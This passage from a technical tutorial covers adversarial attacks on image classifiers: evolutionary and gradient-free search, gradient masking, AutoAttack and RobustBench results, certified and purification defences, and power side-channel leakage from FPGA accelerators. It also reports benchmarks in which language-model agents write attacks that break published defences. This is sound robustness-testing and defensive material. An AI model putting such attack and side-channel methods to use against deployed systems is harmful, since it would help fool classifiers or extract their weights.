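Each ui is a random direction whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, σ sets the size of the cloud, and F is the quantity to change. The result g estimates F's gradient. When σ is small, F(x + σu) is close to F(x) + σ(∇F · u). Multiplying this sum by u and averaging over many samples cancels the constant F(x) and turns the second term into σ∇F, which the formula divides by σ to get ∇F.

The two-pixel classifier from the section on gradients makes this concrete. Its lead is 3 + 0.5a + 0.25b + ReLU(−b − 4), so the true gradient at the original image is (0.5, 0.25). Take σ = 1 and two directions, each with its opposite:

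| Direction u | Lead at x + u | Lead × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.75 | (3.75, 3.75) |
| (−1, −1) | 2.25 | (−2.25, −2.25) |
| (1, −1) | 3.25 | (3.25, −3.25) |
| (−1, 1) | 2.75 | (−2.75, 2.75) |
| Sum divided by 4 | | (0.5, 0.25) |

The estimate is exact here because the two directions happen to be perpendicular and of suitable length. If the second pair were (0.5, −1.5) and its opposite, the estimate would be (0.34, 0.47), 27 degrees off. Sampling in opposite pairs also matters, because with only (1, 1) and (1, −1) the constant 3 doesn't cancel and the estimate is (3.5, 0.25).

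The attack then follows the estimated gradient as PGD follows the true one, with a projection after each step. Roith and colleagues used 50 samples per step, plus one query to check the label. Their σ of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so on a device that accepts only whole grey levels it has the same rounding problem as HopSkipJump's default settings. Testing such a device requires a σ of at least one or two grey levels. A larger σ also averages the gradient over a wider area, which helps when the fine detail is misleading.

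A genetic algorithm never calculates a direction like this. Suppose two parents change the pixels by (−5, 4) and (2, −4), giving leads of 1.5 and 3. A child that inherits the first parent's change to the left pixel and the second parent's change to the right pixel has the changes (−5, −4) and a lead of −0.5, so a single crossover is enough to fool the classifier. The opposite combination, (2, 4), has a lead of 5, which is worse than either parent's. Crossover produces both kinds of child at random, and selection discards the bad ones.

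CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns the shape of the cloud of samples. It ranks the samples, moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones, and stretches the cloud along directions that have recently improved the score. If lowering the left pixel keeps helping, the cloud grows longer in that direction and later samples explore further along it. The step size grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. The method uses only the ranks of the scores, so their scale doesn't affect it.

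The covariance matrix that describes the cloud of candidate changes takes a lot of memory and computation. It has about 4.7 million distinct entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph. Attackers therefore evolve the changes on a coarse grid, or use a diagonal matrix, which records how much each value varies but not how values vary together.

### What else can evolve

A **particle swarm** evolves candidates that each have a position and a velocity. At every step, a particle keeps part of its old velocity and is pulled towards its own best position and the swarm's best:

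```
v' = w·v + r1·(own best − x) + r2·(swarm best − x)
x' = x + v'
```

If a particle has changed a pixel by 2 levels with a velocity of 1, and the best change found so far is 5 for that particle and 8 for the whole swarm, then weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 give a new velocity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × (5 − 2) + 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 4.7 and a new change of 2 + 4.7 = 6.7 levels. Some researchers treat swarms as a separate family from evolutionary algorithms because particles are not eliminated and do not produce offspring.

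Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, used a genetic algorithm that tries to make the change less visible after the attack succeeds. Until the label changes, its fitness function counts only the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. After that, it also subtracts a penalty for the size of the perturbation. They measured size with an S-shaped curve for each pixel, which they argue is closer to human perception than L2. With this measure, the final perturbations on the VGG19 network were about a quarter smaller in L2 than when the penalty used L2, at the same 96% success rate and 5,000 queries.

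POBA-GA selects each candidate with a probability equal to its fitness divided by the total fitness. Before the first success, every fitness value is negative, so the worst candidates get the highest probabilities. The search can still progress because it keeps the best candidates from the parents and children combined. Mutation multiplies a few of the perturbation's values by a number between 0 and 2, so it can't make a zero nonzero or reverse a value's sign. The initial noise therefore limits what the search can find.

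*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduces QuEry Attack, an untargeted attack with mutations chosen to suit convolutional networks. It starts with 70 copies of the image, each covered in vertical stripes one pixel wide. Crossover swaps a run of pixels between two parents, and mutation adds a square of uniform colour. The squares start at a tenth of the image's area, about 71 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 photograph, and shrink during the search. The stripes and squares both come from an earlier attack that uses no population.

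*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) evolves a set of transparent shapes. Seven numbers describe a circle's position, radius, colour and transparency, so 100 circles take 700 numbers, under a quarter of the values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack keeps one set of shapes, mutates it, and replaces it with the mutated version if that is better. With 100 circles, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, targeted attacks on three networks succeeded 94–99% of the time and used about 900 to 1,100 queries on average.

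Williams and Li also report that even their worst settings beat GenAttack. Those settings succeeded in only 54–59% of cases, whereas Alzantot and colleagues reported 96.5% for GenAttack on CIFAR-10 with the same ε. Williams and Li used different networks and also restricted GenAttack to a grid of 8 × 8 cells, which the original CIFAR-10 experiments didn't do. This restriction may well have weakened the attack.

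### Images without an original

Evolution can also create an image from scratch, so there is no original and no ε. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) evolved latent vectors of 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. They set the class of image to generate and rewarded vectors whose images made the classifier's output uncertain or lowered the probability of that class.

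Their success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for objects are shares of all the images generated during the search, so they aren't comparable to success rates elsewhere, which are shares of the photographs attacked. A population that gathers around one misclassified vector will produce thousands of near-copies, and each counts as a success. The rate for digits ranged from about 1% for nines to 72% for threes. The digit classifier was not a convolutional network.

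A more basic problem is that the generator may produce an image of the wrong class. If it is given the class "3" and produces something closer to a 9, the classifier is right to label it "9". Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could recognise every image correctly, but nobody can check millions of images by eye. Testers should show a random sample of the supposed errors to people who don't know the intended class.

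In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search to create "fooling images", which people can't recognize but networks label with high confidence. The search kept the best image found so far for every class, so an image evolved for one class could become the starting point for another. Some images evolved pixel by pixel and looked like television static. Others came from small evolved formulas that draw regular patterns. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet labelled many of these images with over 99% confidence.

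The toy network from the first section has the same weakness. When the left half of a picture is black (0) and the right half is white (3), filter A's pooled result is 8 and filter B's is 3. The scores are then 2.5 and −2.5, so the network classifies the picture as a vertical bar with a probability of 99.3%, higher than the 98% it gave the real bar. This happens because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and a strong edge matches "vertical bar" better than the other class.

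Rejecting labels with low confidence doesn't stop fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining the network with fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet this made new ones harder to evolve, but on MNIST the search kept finding them. Fooling images matter most where no person is watching. At a face-recognition gate, for example, a guard would notice someone holding up a picture of static.

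### Does evolution beat simpler search?

The natural rival is Square Attack, a random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020. It has one candidate and no crossover:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each changed by +ε or −ε in every colour channel.
2. Pick a random square and change it by +ε or −ε in every channel.
3. Query the network, and keep the square only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label.
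4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Roith and colleagues compared published and new results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They were interested in consensus-based optimisation (CBO), in which each candidate moves towards a weighted average of the population that favours better candidates. Each candidate also takes a random step, which is larger the further it is from that average. The query averages include only successful runs.

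| Attack | Inception-v3, failures | Inception-v3, average queries | ResNet-50, failures | ResNet-50, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 0.2% | 1,044 |
| CMA-ES | 0.8% | 630 | 0.0% | 270 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 2.8% | 533 | 1.0% | 263 |
| CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 0.1% | 250 |
| One candidate, random mutation | 2.7% | 510 | 0.4% | 218 |
| CBO with random squares | 1.2% | 227 | 0.0% | 96 |
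| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |

Square Attack does best on both measures. The rows for CMA-ES, the single mutated candidate and Square Attack come from other papers, which may have used different images, so small differences mean little. But NES needed seven times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception-v3 and fourteen times as many on ResNet-50. Part of the reason is that NES uses 51 queries to take and check its first step, while Square Attack's opening stripes often fool the network by themselves.

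When Roith and colleagues replaced CBO's usual random noise with random squares (second-last row), the average number of queries on ResNet-50 fell from 250 to 96. The shape of the changes therefore mattered more than the choice between a population and a single candidate, which helps to explain the other rows. The population did help, because the search took more queries when they switched off the drift towards the average, but it did no better than Square Attack's single candidate.

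In a variant of CBO that they call consensus hopping, the candidates jump straight to their weighted average and then spread out again by a fixed amount. They proved that, with unlimited samples and small steps, both consensus hopping and NES approximately follow the gradient. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, consensus hopping averaged 1,833 queries and NES 1,823, while ordinary CBO needed 494. Some methods called evolutionary are therefore gradient descent with an estimated gradient, and they can get stuck where gradient descent does.

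Lapid and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about evolution, but their ImageNet results differed little between attacks. With a budget of 6/255 on Inception-v3, their QuEry Attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 images with a median of 276 queries, Square Attack on 99.0% with 263, and a particle swarm on 95% with 285. With budgets of 12/255 or more, QuEry Attack's median was 22 queries or fewer on all three ImageNet networks. Since the first generation has 70 members, the typical run at these budgets ended before any crossover or mutation.

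On CIFAR-10, QuEry Attack beat Square Attack by up to 12 percentage points with a perturbation budget of 6/255, but the Square Attack runs look faulty. Square Attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the budget grew from 6/255 to 24/255, and it also fell with a larger budget on MNIST. A larger budget should never lower a well-run attack's success rate, so these figures can't be used to show that evolution is better.

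Evolution has the advantage in some harder searches. In the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, differential evolution succeeded on 15.4% of images. Roith and colleagues found that mutating a single candidate succeeded on only 5.9% with the same query limit. The single-candidate method's successful runs took a median of 18 queries, compared with 785 for differential evolution, because it solved only the easy images.

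Methods that learn a direction also do better in targeted attacks on ImageNet. With a limit of 100,000 queries, CMA-ES never failed on Inception-v3 and averaged 6,662 queries, while NES failed on 1.7% of images and CBO on 3.5%. Roith and colleagues suggest that CBO is weaker because a targeted solution often lies in a small region at the edge of the perturbation budget, and averaging candidates pulls them back towards the middle.

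Nesmachnow and Toutouh also compared evolution with a simpler method, a local search that restarts when it stops improving. With the same number of evaluations, evolution produced 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified objects. But their count includes near-copies, which favours any method whose population converges on similar images.

### Choosing an attack and spotting a stalled search

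A tester with reliable gradients should start with PGD and add a gradient-free attack as a check. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, PGD left 89.6% of images correctly classified, CBO 88.5% and Square Attack 88.3%, though the last two used up to a million queries per image. The small difference means PGD missed some errors. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch such errors.

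With scores but no gradients, the choice depends on the goal:

| Goal | Start with | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, L-infinity budget | Square Attack | CMA-ES on a coarse grid |
| A chosen label, L-infinity budget | CMA-ES or NES on a coarse grid | GenAttack, especially if inputs are rounded or randomised |
| A few changed pixels | Differential evolution | More restarts |
| Realistic new images | Evolved latent vectors | A different generator |

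Attacks can rank differently by running time than by number of queries. Square Attack needs the result of each query before selecting the next square, whereas an evolutionary attack can send all the members of a generation to the network together. With a service that accepts batches, or an accelerator whose pipeline can hold several images at once, evaluating a population takes less time but the same number of queries.

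A failed evolutionary attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has checked that the search was still working. Measuring the best fitness and the average difference between candidates in each generation is usually enough to check this.

**Lost diversity** means the candidates have become near-copies, so crossover produces almost nothing new. With ε = 0.05, two members of GenAttack's first generation differ by an average of 8.5 grey levels per value. If all six members descend from one recent parent, mutation at the CIFAR-10 settings keeps them only about 0.6 levels apart. If the difference falls to that level while the attack is still failing, the tester should restart with fresh noise or enlarge the population.

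If **fitness is flat** and every candidate has exactly the same value, the interface may be rounding the scores. For example, a service that reports probabilities to two decimal places can keep returning 0.00 for an unlikely target class after small changes to the image. The tester can use unrounded scores if the device exposes them, or make larger changes until the scores change. If the fitness values differ but the best one has stopped rising, the search has probably reached a local peak.

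When the search stalls, GenAttack makes its mutations smaller and rarer, whereas Art-Attack becomes more likely to replace a shape's properties with new random ones. Smaller mutations suit a varied population that keeps overshooting, but they worsen the stall if the candidates are already near-copies. The tester should therefore check the population's diversity before adjusting the mutation rate.

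It also helps to spend the same number of queries on independent random noise within the budget. If the evolved candidates are no fitter than the best random ones, selection isn't working, and the first thing to check is the sign of the fitness function. The tester should count each failed run at the full query limit or report the success rate beside the median query count. Otherwise, an attack that succeeds only on easy images can appear efficient.

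## Judging a robustness result and choosing a defence

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because some defences block the attack without removing the errors it looks for. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Any reported figure is only an upper limit, since a better attack can lower it.

### How a defence hides gradients

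Gradient masking means a network's gradients are zero, random or misleading even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Some defences cause it on purpose and others by accident.

The simplest cause is a step with no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 grey levels before passing the image to the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, whose lead is 3 + 0.5a + 0.25b + ReLU(−b − 4). Both original pixels are multiples of 8, so rounding removes any tiny change to them. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD started at the original image never moves.

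An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when running the classifier but ignores it when calculating the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With a budget of 8 and a step size of 6, it works in two steps:

| Step | Slope used (a, b) | Change after projection | Change after rounding | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | +0.5, +0.25 | −6, −6 | −8, −8 | 1 |
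| 2 | +0.5, −0.75 | −8, 0 | −8, 0 | −1 |

Random steps, such as resizing each image by a random amount, mislead the attack in another way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 on half of the random draws and lowers it by 1 on the other half. A gradient from one draw points the wrong way half the time, but the average is +1, which has the correct sign. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws, as in attacks on printed objects.

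Randomness can also distort the count of successes. If an altered image fools the network on 30% of runs, a test that runs each image once will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success.

Ordinary adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues showing that the TRADES variant does so at some batch sizes and learning rates.

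### Defences that later attacks broke

After their attack on defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner broke ten more defences in 2017. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that most of them relied on masked gradients. Talluri counts seven that they broke, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including several that had already been tested this way. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

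A designer's own failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The designer has little incentive to spend months breaking the defence, and an attack that works on one defence may need substantial changes to work on another.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that results would depend less on how well each team tuned its attack. It has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

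1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adds momentum and shortens its own steps when progress stalls.
2. **Targeted APGD** aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss divides the gap between two class scores by the spread among the highest scores, so a network can't weaken the attack by multiplying all its scores by a constant.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary with another class.
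4. **Square Attack**, the random search from the previous section, uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

Talluri writes that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended networks and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it isn't adaptive. RobustBench, an online leaderboard of defended networks, therefore lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. In these cases, a further attack lowered the figure:

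| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the network it was based on |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |

MeanSparse is an add-on for networks already trained adversarially. It removes small variations in a layer's outputs around their average, which also removes some of the gradient. The CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% without the add-on, and RobustBench lists 42.66% for the CIFAR-100 network. MeanSparse seems to have made both networks slightly less robust, although their measured robust accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.1 points under AutoAttack alone.

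RobustBench generally excludes defences that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input. According to its documentation, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, though there can be exceptions that come with a proof.

### An evolved network that resisted only a weak attack

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used evolutionary search to design a network instead of an attack. Each candidate was a CNN architecture that they trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 10 to 30 minutes. They wanted to find layouts that are robust without adversarial training. The fitness combined clean accuracy C, measured on unaltered images, with accuracy A under FGSM:

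```
fitness = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A)
```

The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, which gives a fitness of 0.798. At that point, an extra percentage point of clean accuracy raises the fitness more than twice as much as an extra point of accuracy under attack.

After longer normal training, this network kept 47.88% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for the human-chosen starting design (itself the product of an earlier evolutionary search). Under 20 steps of PGD, this network's accuracy fell to 0.13%. Valentim and colleagues had chosen FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving too little difference between candidates to select the better ones. As a result, the search selected only for resistance to FGSM.

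With adversarial training, the evolved network had 40.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than the starting design's 47.13%. It did better under L2 attacks, with 70.98% compared to 60.79%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the evolved network, which is eight times larger, needed a different training schedule. That may be true, but their results don't support using evolved architectures as a defence against L-infinity attacks.

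### A checklist for reported results

1. **Which images count?** The 40.40% above is a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all test images, it is 33.96%, and only this figure is comparable with RobustBench.
2. **How strong was the attack?** A result under FGSM alone says almost nothing. For an L-infinity or L2 budget, AutoAttack is the minimum.
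3. **Do gradient-free attacks find more errors than gradient attacks?** If so, the gradients are probably masked.
4. **Did the attack include the whole defence?** An attack on the classifier alone doesn't test a filter or detector placed in front of it.
5. **How many random draws did the test use?** Talluri recommends at least 50 for defences that purify the input with random noise.
6. **Does the defended network beat the one it was built from?** MeanSparse fails this check on both datasets.
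7. **Is the network still useful?** A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust on cats. Valentim and colleagues had to penalise candidates like this during their search.
8. **How many images did the test cover?** At a robust accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 images and one point with 10,000.
9. **Did anyone test the deployed version?** Rounding to 8 bits can change both the accuracy and the gradients.

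A result that passes all nine checks can still overstate a network's robustness. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is the defence with the best record against adaptive attacks. Normal training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after the attacker has done their worst:

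```
minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of  [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  L(θ; x + δ, y) ]
```

The attack searches for the inner maximum, usually with a few steps of PGD, and an ordinary weight update on the altered images works toward the outer minimum. Because the weights keep changing, the program has to attack every batch afresh. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes about eight times as long.

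Adversarial training takes less computation with a single-step method than with PGD. On RobustBench, a network trained with a fast single-step method has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of the larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. However, single-step training can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks, so a tester should check these networks with PGD during training.

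Most of the progress since 2018 has come from larger networks and more data. The current RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the original photographs. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such data on a vision transformer. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.9% with only the original photographs to 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every original.

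Wu and colleagues trained on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Their smaller transformer ran for 2,000 epochs at 10.34 updates a second and reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger one ran for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 updates a second and reached 74.97%. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, these runs took about 2.6 and 43 hours, so the larger model trained for about 16 times as long to gain 3.7 points.

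Large robust networks are also a poor fit for small chips. WideResNet-70-16, which many of the top leaderboard entries use, needs 38.8 billion operations for a 32 × 32 image, 2.5 times as many as VGG-16 needs for a full-sized photograph. The best PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network, has a robust accuracy of 58.50%, and two compressed networks on the leaderboard reach 57.14% and 40.41%. These figures are a better guide for someone defending a camera than the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

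### The cost in normal accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against a similar network | Loss against the best ordinary network |
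|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The comparison with a similar network is more useful because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. It is still imperfect, since Bunzel had no figure for the exact architecture of about half of the networks and used a related one. Many of the robust networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary ones didn't have, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

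The averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much clean accuracy current methods lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. Bunzel lists the most robust network at 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but this is the MeanSparse network whose robust accuracy falls to 73.10% under BPDA. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench that has held up is 73.71%, from a network with 93.68% clean accuracy.

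Wu and colleagues' larger transformer scores higher, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, though the robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone. On ImageNet, the top network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 62.12% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

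A certified defence proves that no change within a given budget can alter the label, so no future attack can overturn the result. Randomised smoothing, in the form introduced by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label's true share of the noisy copies is at least p, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the result:

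```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution's cumulative function. The formula holds because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the size of the shift, d, is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the label's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

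For example, a network might label 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image "ship", where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has σ = 0.25. The true share is then at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At a distance of 0.2 from the original image, at least 68% of noisy copies would still be labelled "ship".

This radius is small. It covers a change of one grey level in all 3,072 values, an L2 distance of 0.22, but not a change of two levels, which gives 0.43. Covering every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. Even if the network gave all 10,000 copies the same label, the radius would be only 0.80. A larger σ increases the radius, but the network then has to recognise much noisier images, which lowers its normal accuracy.

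The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a certified label can still be wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and offers little assurance against patches or rotations, whose L2 size is usually far above R. A useful property for accelerators is that it also holds for an 8-bit network if the device adds the noise before rounding. The main drawback is time, since running 10,000 copies at 19 milliseconds each takes just over three minutes per image.

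Another approach calculates the range of values that each layer can produce for any input within the budget. RobustBench includes a small CNN trained for this kind of proof, which certifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

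### Purifying the input

Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before classification. In the most studied version, the defence adds noise to the image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is attractive because the classifier doesn't need to be retrained.

Early tests of purification gave high robust accuracies, but they used approximate gradients through the many cleaning steps and too few random draws. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness collapses when the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and samples enough draws. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies didn't prevent this, and Xiao and colleagues confirmed the result independently. Purification also adds a large network to every inference, so it is a poor choice for an embedded device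 even where it helps.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks used to need a specialist, which gave obscure defences some accidental protection. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures how far language-model agents can replace that specialist. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce adversarial examples that beat the defence. Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. Those papers gave 51 real implementations, and the team added 24 tidier ones from a teaching course.

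In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 3.5 only 13%. The agents therefore improved much faster on untidy research code than the exercises suggested. Breaking an implementation doesn't always refute the paper that proposed the defence, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned.

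These results are from 2025, and the logs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* also cover no model later than that year, so the 37% is very likely too low for current agents. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers. A tester can now ask an agent to write an adaptive attack and check it by measuring accuracy on the altered images, so a defence should get no credit for being unbroken if nobody has tried to break it.

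### Does small-norm robustness matter?

Critics of these benchmarks argue that real attackers don't limit themselves to changes of 8 grey levels. The attackers in the earlier phishing and road-sign examples cropped images or covered part of the scene, which supports this argument. Talluri also describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended networks. When they counted only the worst attack for each network, accuracy was below the level of random guessing.

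A related criticism is that small-norm robustness doesn't make a network's judgements match people's. The robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their test images did no better than a coin toss at predicting people's choices. Another 17 robust networks matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time, but participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the more robust networks were no closer to human judgement, but this is weak evidence because they all came from the top of the same leaderboard and differed little in robustness.

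Reznik and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of adversarial training, because it constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images, and their images lay outside that distance. They also cite evidence in favour of robust networks from an earlier experiment on small images, in which people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones when the two disagreed.

Small-norm robustness seems to carry over to some other attacks. Wang's large ImageNet network, trained only against L-infinity changes, beat the previous best results for such networks by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks. Small-norm robustness is also a minimum requirement against anyone who can edit the image file, because they can always choose to make small changes. A leaderboard score is therefore useful for comparing training methods, but it can't predict how often a product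 will fail in real-world use.

### Matching the defence to the product

A camera sold to the public needs a defence that still works when the attacker has the weights. This rules out gradient masking and favours adversarial training of a network small enough for the chip. Smoothing is too slow for video on such a device, since even 100 noisy copies of each frame would take 1.9 seconds at SqueezeNet's speed. On a web service with faster hardware, smoothing is practical when a wrong label would do serious harm and the likely changes to the input are small. Query detection can also be added there, though it will raise some false alarms.

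The inner maximum in the min-max formula can range over whatever the attacker can really do, such as placing a sticker anywhere on a sign or photographing it from different angles, and not only over small-norm perturbations. If stickers are the main threat, training against them is more useful than gaining a few more points of robust accuracy at 8/255. The tester should then attack the network with stickers that the training didn't include, and measure how much accuracy the network has lost on clean signs.

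## Measuring what an FPGA accelerator leaks

A power side-channel attack, unlike evasion, targets the chip that runs the network. It is possible because the power a circuit draws varies with the numbers it processes. A tester should measure how strong this effect is on the device before trying to extract anything.

### Why power depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 charges a wire and the transistors connected to it, which draws current from the supply, while a bit that keeps its value draws almost none. The supply lines have some resistance, so each burst of current makes the voltage on the chip dip for a few nanoseconds.

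Switching one bit adds very little to an accelerator's power use. Moini, Deric and colleagues estimate in *Voltage Sensor Implementations for Remote Power Attacks on FPGAs* that a flip-flop (a one-bit memory) and its wiring use about 16 microwatts when the bit switches on every clock cycle. The accelerator of Mousouliotis and Keramidas uses an estimated 4.3 watts, about 270,000 times as much. The chips and clock speeds differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

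Attackers can't calculate the exact current, so they use a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal from the data. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. When a register changes from 0101 to 0110, its last two bits flip, so the distance is 2. The Hamming weight is the number of 1 bits in a single value, so 0101 and 0110 each have a weight of 2. If a register starts at zero, the distance to its next value equals that value's weight. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weight for the first product that an arithmetic unit stores and the distance for every later one.

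The toy network from the first section shows how this works in a convolution. When filter A covers the top left of the image, an 8-bit register holding the running sum goes through these values:

| Product added | Running sum | Register | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 00000000 | |
| 1 × −1 | −1 | 11111111 | 8 |
| 3 × 1 | 2 | 00000010 | 7 |
| 3 × 1 | 5 | 00000101 | 3 |
| 1 × −1 | 4 | 00000100 | 1 |
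| 2 × 1 | 6 | 00000110 | 1 |

The other four products are zero and flip no bits. The first two changes flip the most bits because chips normally store −1 as all ones, so a sum that crosses zero flips most of the register. In the 32-bit registers that Brosch and colleagues used, the first step would flip all 32 bits. The number of flips depends on both the pixels and the weights, so an attacker who knows the pixels can use correlation power analysis to test guesses about the weights.

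### Probes outside the chip

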